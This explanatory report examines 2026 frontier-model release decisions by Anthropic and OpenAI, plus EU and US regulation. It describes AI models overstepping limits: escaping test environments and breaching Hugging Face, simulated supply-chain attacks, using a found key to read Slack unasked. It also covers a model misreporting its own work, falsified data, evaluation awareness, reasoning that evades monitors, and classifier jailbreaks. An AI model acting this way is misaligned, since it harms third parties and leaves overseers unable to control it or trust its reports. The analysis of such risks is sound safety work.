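On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an attacker crash a machine or take control of it. It could also write exploits, the code that takes advantage of such flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) rates the model above all but the best human experts at this work.

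Most of the evidence came from real software. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

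DataNorth AI's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that the model turned 72.4% of the vulnerabilities it identified into working exploits, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do.

The scores alone would hardly justify withholding a model, since nobody has established what score makes one dangerous. The flaws are better evidence because the software's maintainers can check them, and maintainers had already fixed all three of these examples. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company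 had the description in April. The total of "thousands" of flaws was still Anthropic's own count.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. By mid-June it had added about 150 organisations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

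Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders time to secure the systems it could be used to attack. Once the partners fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against an updated system, whichever model they have. How much this helps depends on how many flaws the partners can fix before somebody else builds an equally capable model. Anthropic expected that to happen soon. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that by early July the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 had announced a tool that it said matched Mythos.

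Anthropic wanted to eventually offer models of this class to everyone. It first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable Opus model. The staged release began with a well-chosen group, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards would have to work before it widened access.

### Whether to believe the warning

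Mint, an Indian newspaper, pointed out that Anthropic had built and tested the model itself, and stood to gain if people thought it was far ahead of its rivals. The company's annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Glasswing partners would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for Opus.

An earlier alarm about releasing a model had proved false. In 2019 OpenAI at first declared its new language model, GPT-2, too dangerous to release. OpenAI's research director at the time was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The company released GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model later that year, and far more powerful models have followed without a catastrophe.

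Mint nevertheless thought Amodei might be right this time, because the flaws were serious and Google had joined Glasswing despite competing with Anthropic. Google's participation is only moderate evidence, since any software company would want a tool that finds its bugs, even if the maker had exaggerated its abilities. The GPT-2 comparison is weak because OpenAI was predicting how people might misuse a model, while Anthropic could show software developers specific holes in their own programs.

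Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### The same model behind safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, so the argument for releasing Fable 5 depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

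The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that screened requests and answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin annoys legitimate users, but it means someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material.

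The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and probably, in time, a universal one, so it monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic said these layers of protection made the risk comparable to that of models already on the market, a comparison that applies a marginal-risk standard.

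Fable 5 also had considerable benefits. In the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance-style projects, it completed 16.1% of the projects to a professional standard, about twice as many as the next-best model.

Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models and at first hid from users when the limit applied. The company said it was worried about AI development speeding up, but critics suspected it of trying not to help its competitors. Either motive would have led to the same restriction, so the restriction isn't evidence for one over the other. After a backlash, Anthropic made the limit visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff."

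### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety describes the ban as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

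The order reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company had seen Fable 5 identify a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

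Anthropic later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon had also obtained code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. Anthropic warned that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the same standard to every company.

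The government's position is harder to assess because the government explained so little of it in public. In support of that position, the Center for AI Safety argued that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily bypass them, the public would have access to roughly the model that Anthropic had withheld.

Anthropic described what Amazon had obtained, but an official also had to consider what else the same weakness might expose. A harmless demonstration shows only the minimum exposure, so someone had to test whether the bypass also worked on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic later concluded that the bypass reached only into the safety margin, which supports the company's view, but it published that conclusion more than two weeks after the order.

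A short suspension while experts check a warning can be reasonable, as with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. American health officials published the six cases that worried them and discussed the evidence in open meetings. By contrast, even Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, was unsure how to interpret the Fable order, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted an open legal process based on technical facts.

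### How access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. It stopped the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic judged that the few answers that got through lacked the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

A 99% success rate is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would get through, though monitoring might catch the attacker first. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, so it provides little evidence about techniques that nobody has found yet.

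The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. If they did consider the old safeguards that strong, the order looks less necessary in hindsight. But the public has only Anthropic's account, because officials had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations.

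On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5's return to a group of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department gave its conditional approval after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. A letter from Lutnick reportedly said these included looking for security risks, working with the government on future releases and reporting malicious activity. Officials thus gained a continuing role in the company's launches from an order that had concerned a single weakness in one model.

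The episode also revealed the lack of a threshold for withdrawing a model. Anthropic began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little skill and effort does an attack then require?
- How easily could other people find or obtain the technique?

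By Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon reported would score close to zero on the first question. The draft would help developers decide which weaknesses to fix first, and Anthropic promised to start work immediately on the most severe ones. But the draft includes no score at which a developer should switch the model off, so the same dispute could recur with the next jailbreak.

Tech Brew questioned what the ban had achieved, noting that a Chinese model had just matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. The suspension led to a better classifier and further government testing, but Anthropic could probably have provided both without withdrawing the model, because it can update a classifier while the model is running. The strongest reason for suspending access was that officials could not quickly rule out a wider weakness.

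### Why Anthropic could switch it off

Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anthropic can therefore end everyone's access by refusing their requests.

Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded when Fable 5 was withdrawn. *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied at 9:57 pm Eastern time, and a minute later the script received an error message. Anthropic had received the order at 5:21 pm, so the withdrawal took a little over four and a half hours.

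Switching off a model prevents further use but doesn't undo what people have already done with it. An attacker keeps any exploits the model has written. A competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying this through almost 29 million exchanges with Claude.

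A developer that knows more about its users can also suspend one group without cutting off the rest. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept the models available to Americans. In October it expanded a programme that gives verified security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with looser restrictions for those who qualify. The programme was not designed to check nationality, but records from this kind of verification could help a developer withdraw access more selectively.

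### When the weights are public

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", because anyone can download, copy and share the weights indefinitely. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards cheaply by training the model a little further, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Separate classifiers like those protecting Fable 5 would not help, because a person running a downloaded model could leave them out.

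Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of openness instead of a choice between open and closed. A rigorous risk assessment and evidence of safety would determine how openly a developer could share a model. They would allow wider sharing of capable models under the right conditions, but restrict or withhold a model if there were a credible threat of misuse. They do not take the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety, because models are improving quickly and damage could come before anyone recognises the danger.

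The break-even formula shows how much stricter the threshold should be for a release that nobody can reverse. Suppose a safe model would do 1 unit of good a month for two years, or 24 units, and a dangerous one would do 100 units of net harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and would notice the harm and withdraw the model after a month, the loss is 100, so release is worthwhile if the probability of danger is below 24/124, or about 19%. If the developer publishes the weights and the harm continues for two years, the loss is 2,400 and the limit falls to about 1%.

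Open release lets scientists study the model directly and programmers in poorer countries adapt it. But in this example, publishing the weights would have to do 24 times as much good to justify the same 19% risk. The gap would shrink if the developer were slow to notice the harm, and would disappear if all the damage came from one attack in the first week. A developer should therefore not rely on being able to withdraw a model when the main danger is a single catastrophic attack.

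Open models also limit how long a developer can protect the public by withholding a closed one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that lag still holds, withholding a model like Mythos Preview gives defenders about that long to prepare.

### The halt announced in November

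Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available in September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

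Johnson's article treats this halt as part of the six-week training delay, but Business Today and Scripps News describe the two separately. Amodei said he would reconsider the training delay in January, but he gave no date for resuming releases.

He gave no measurable criterion either. A classifier can miss dangerous requests or block harmless ones, and a developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Anthropic could catch the remaining dangerous request by blocking more harmless ones, as it did with Fable 5's safety margin, or try to build a better classifier. A usable criterion would need a limit for each kind of error and someone to measure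 them.

The release of Fable 5.2 could be consistent with the halt. A more capable model can do more damage when a classifier misses something, so a classifier that was good enough for Fable 5.2 might be inadequate for its successor. But Anthropic did not publish the standard for either model, so outsiders can't tell whether it raised its standard or applied the same one to a more dangerous model.

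### What the halt cost

Amodei called the delays to releases and internal use "costly" but gave no figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His claim is plausible, because rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

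Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the halt to hurt the company much, but it doesn't show that the halt was a marketing exercise. Investors were also reacting to everything else in the essay and to rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

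Some critics saw self-interest in the rest of the essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that the regulation Amodei proposed would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Others thought Anthropic was doing too little. Shortly before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

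A company that benefits from looking careful can still have good reason to be careful. In April, software developers could check Anthropic's warning against their own code. The November halt is much harder to check, because Amodei did not say which launches he had postponed or how good the classifiers had to become.

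## GPT-6 Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks. On 28 September it announced that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published no limit on the probability of harm for either model, and mainly compared each model with its predecessor.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

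OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks under the company's Preparedness Framework. One is being able to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help. The other is being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

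Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at High, the level below Critical. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it has no plans to release it, so the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it acted before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

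In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards and expanded its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

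OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 recent ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that, when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

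These examples come from only a few programs, but the first definition of Critical requires "many" systems. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement and chose the more cautious reading.

### The argument for release

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user might get its help with an attack, or the model might attack something without being asked. To counter misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, screened conversations with classifiers, and applied stricter rules to suspicious accounts. It relied mainly on training to prevent unauthorised actions by the model, and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

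OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. A programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Using its framework's phrase, OpenAI concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no probability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, makes seven main points, and five of them compare Astra with earlier models. The table shows some of the comparisons from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

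| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

In the test with the planted target, OpenAI used very hard hacking tasks from the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face breach. It hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that system, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI cautioned that the test covered just two planted services and is limited evidence about other situations.

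Some of the comparisons favour the newer model because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that its attacker programs wrote to defeat earlier models. If two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and testers keep only the prompts that defeat the older model, it will score 0% and the newer one about 90%. Tests with attackers that adapt to each model avoid this problem, and Astra also did better than its predecessors on those.

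### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The model sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. It submitted malicious code to open-source projects unrelated to the challenge, used fake identities, and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real project was harmed.

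How often Astra did this depended heavily on the instructions. In results OpenAI included in the system card, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes it went ahead after only an automated reply, even when its reasoning showed it had recognised the reply as automated.

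These rates come from simulated challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, so they do not measure how often the released product attacks anyone. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it may behave differently when it believes they are real. AISI did not find that possibility very reassuring, because models from other companies had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before real security incidents.

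The result makes OpenAI's own test less reassuring. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but it attacked outside targets in about one in eight of AISI's runs when the instructions left internet access open. AISI's findings in the system card don't include a rate for Sol, so they don't show whether Astra attacks outside targets more or less often than its predecessor. In a separate evaluation, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

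Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had three days to test a near-final version. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

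### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors read this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect misconduct from what the model writes and does.

Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When told not to think about a history question, Astra described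 a mug on a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage copies of its internal systems without getting caught. A specialised monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every successful attempt. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses did less well, and sometimes failed to raise the alarm that summons the company's security team.

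Before the release, reports that Astra used recurrent depth alarmed safety researchers. The technique moves some reasoning out of readable text and into the model's internal calculations. According to Rediff, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, called it "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". He had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and said the investigation relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning.

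Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting" and said the design change was more limited than some reports implied. He agreed that this kind of monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but attributed the decline to other causes. For a release decision, the size of the decline matters more than its cause, and OpenAI measured a substantial decline in its own tests.

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The most worrying results came mainly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave in other tests. The second reason is partly circular, because OpenAI identified misconduct in the simulated coding tasks by having a monitor read the model's reasoning, and a model that reveals less will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. For this to explain the whole drop from 73 flags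 to 34, the monitor would have to miss more than half of the cases it would have caught with Sol. That is a large share, so Astra probably did behave better in this test, but the improvement may be smaller than the drop in flags suggests.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review, also argues that some results OpenAI presents as good news about Astra's alignment could be warning signs.

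OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This promise could become a condition for future releases, but OpenAI did not define the limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later proposed monitorability as the first check in a set of industry thresholds, but again did not set a passing level.

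### Why OpenAI withheld the next model

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

The model had become more persistent. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. For example, if the system denies access to a file needed to repair a program, a lazy model gives up, while a persistent one looks for another way to finish the repair. It may find a permitted workaround or bypass the restriction, and training that rewards finished work can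 encourage both.

The released Astra had the same fault to some degree. In one simulated task, an employee asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a service's secret key and used the key to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, without asking permission.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI's bar was extremely high. Neither account includes a numerical threshold or the model's test scores, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

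Withholding the model was also a limited sacrifice, because users don't want an assistant that misreports its own work and OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further for use in later products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision shows that OpenAI will reject a finished model that is worse in ways customers would notice. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that customers loved but that was dangerous to other people.

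### The previous model as a standard

A developer that compares a model with its predecessor doesn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and some testing errors matter less because they affect both models. For example, a grader that misses half of the harmful answers from each model can still identify the worse one. The comparison can also stop a release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

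But comparing a model with the last release takes that release's risk as given. In the simulated office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes in 8% of runs and Astra in 3%. A model that did so in 5% would be a clear improvement as Sol's successor but a regression as Astra's, so whether it passed would depend on when OpenAI finished it. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been safer than Sol, which OpenAI had released.

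With a moving baseline, small regressions can add up without tests revealing them. If each model gets 1,000 test runs, a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 3.5% is too small to distinguish from chance. Ten such rises would bring the rate back to Sol's 8%, possibly without any single comparison showing a statistically significant increase. Comparing each model with the best earlier one, as well as the latest, would make that drift easier to detect. It would not help with a model that fails just as often but can do more damage when it does.

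The comparison also doesn't settle whether to release a model that improves in some ways and gets worse in others. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and received more flags for searching for login credentials, so a rule against any regression would have blocked its release. OpenAI accepted those regressions but rejected the ones in GPT-6.1 Astra. That may have been sensible, because deceiving users is a more direct problem than writing less reasoning. But OpenAI did not publish a rule for deciding which regressions are acceptable.

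### What a safety case adds

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could write a safety case to justify an AI model, as Britain's nuclear operators had to do for their reactors. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

An imaginary case for Astra might have these parts:

- The claim is that Astra, with its safeguards and access limits, has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues use this limit in their own example.
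- The argument is that such an event requires either a malicious user or an unauthorised action by the model, and that the safeguards make both sufficiently unlikely.
- The evidence includes refusal rates, attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards, and simulations of ordinary work.
- The assumptions are that the testers resemble real attackers, that Astra behaves the same way outside tests, and that different safeguards do not share a weakness.

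If a developer writes down its assumptions, a reviewer can check them. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the disguised cyber requests in OpenAI's test. If a classifier independently caught 99% of those, only 0.085% of the requests would get past both safeguards. If the same disguises worked on both, the figure could be close to 8.5%, a hundred times higher. The reviewer could therefore ask for a test of both safeguards together. To turn that result into a yearly probability of disaster, the developer would also need to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do.

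OpenAI published a conclusion about Astra and a good deal of evidence, but little of the argument needed to connect them. It did not explain, as a safety case would require, why a refusal rate of 91.5% was sufficient or whether 85% would have been.

Critics of safety cases warn that they can create false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners in other industries consider them effective. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably show that far more dangerous models are safe.

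### Reviews before and after training

On the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation much earlier than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write this documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company doubted that a safety case for an AI model could soon be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because models develop new behaviours at each level of ability.

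卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. After the training team writes its case, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw in the case triggers plans to pause all affected runs.

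thezvi thought full implementation would be a large improvement but might still not be enough for a sufficiently advanced model. One objection was that a case built from a list of known dangers can leave out the unknown ones. Another was that OpenAI should treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave during research, so at that stage it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring and keeps training environments off the live internet. A model that employees use for practical work needs wider access, and OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour.

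Reviewers cannot assume that a model will stay isolated. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

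OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face breach with the new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The September incident is better evidence of how well the monitors work, because the engineers had not seen that escape when they set them up.

### Who judges the case

The main objection to this system is that OpenAI writes the safety case, chooses the tests and decides whether its own argument is good enough. The person who writes the dissent and the leaders with a veto all work for the company. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the advice of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. A British nuclear operator wrote its own safety case too, but government inspectors could refuse to let it build.

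There is a reasonable case for having the developer write the first draft, because it knows the model best. Buhl and colleagues recommend an independent review, which is easier when the reasoning is explicit. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations what it called "deep access" to its models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

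This goes well beyond Apollo's three days with Astra, and could expose a weak argument before a release. But the arrangement ITPro describes provides for access and public reports and gives the assessors no power to block a release, so OpenAI could still release a model whose safety case they found inadequate.

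## Thresholds set by governments and shared standards

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to stop a release, which the outside assessors who now have access to OpenAI's models lack. American states have instead required developers to publish their own thresholds. In the autumn of 2026 several companies proposed industry standards and federal laws that would go further.

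### The European code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model's use in making biological weapons. It presumes that a model poses such risks if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance another way.

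Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and justify the decision. For each type of risk, they define measurable tiers, usually capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. They may continue to develop or offer the model only if they judge each risk and the total risk acceptable.

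The Code fills two gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found in company policies, which often had no safety margin and rarely explained how to add up different risks. But the Code sets no figure for acceptable risk or for the size of the margin. Two signatories could set limits that differ by a factor of 100 and both comply, if each gives good reasons.

The Commission's AI Office judges whether a company's reasons are good. Signatories normally send it a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market, but don't need its approval first. If the Office doubts a company's reasoning, it can demand documents, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require stronger safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its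 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company therefore can't settle a dispute with the AI Office by showing that it followed its own criteria. But the Office has no official limit to cite, so it would have to explain why the company's reasoning was inadequate for that particular model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds, their safeguards, and how they review both before deploying a model. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but it cannot block a release.

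New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. That version banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the March 2026 amendments removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, likewise describes a government power to block dangerous deployments as going beyond current law.

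| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, who must justify it to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Can officials stop a release? | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. For example, it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

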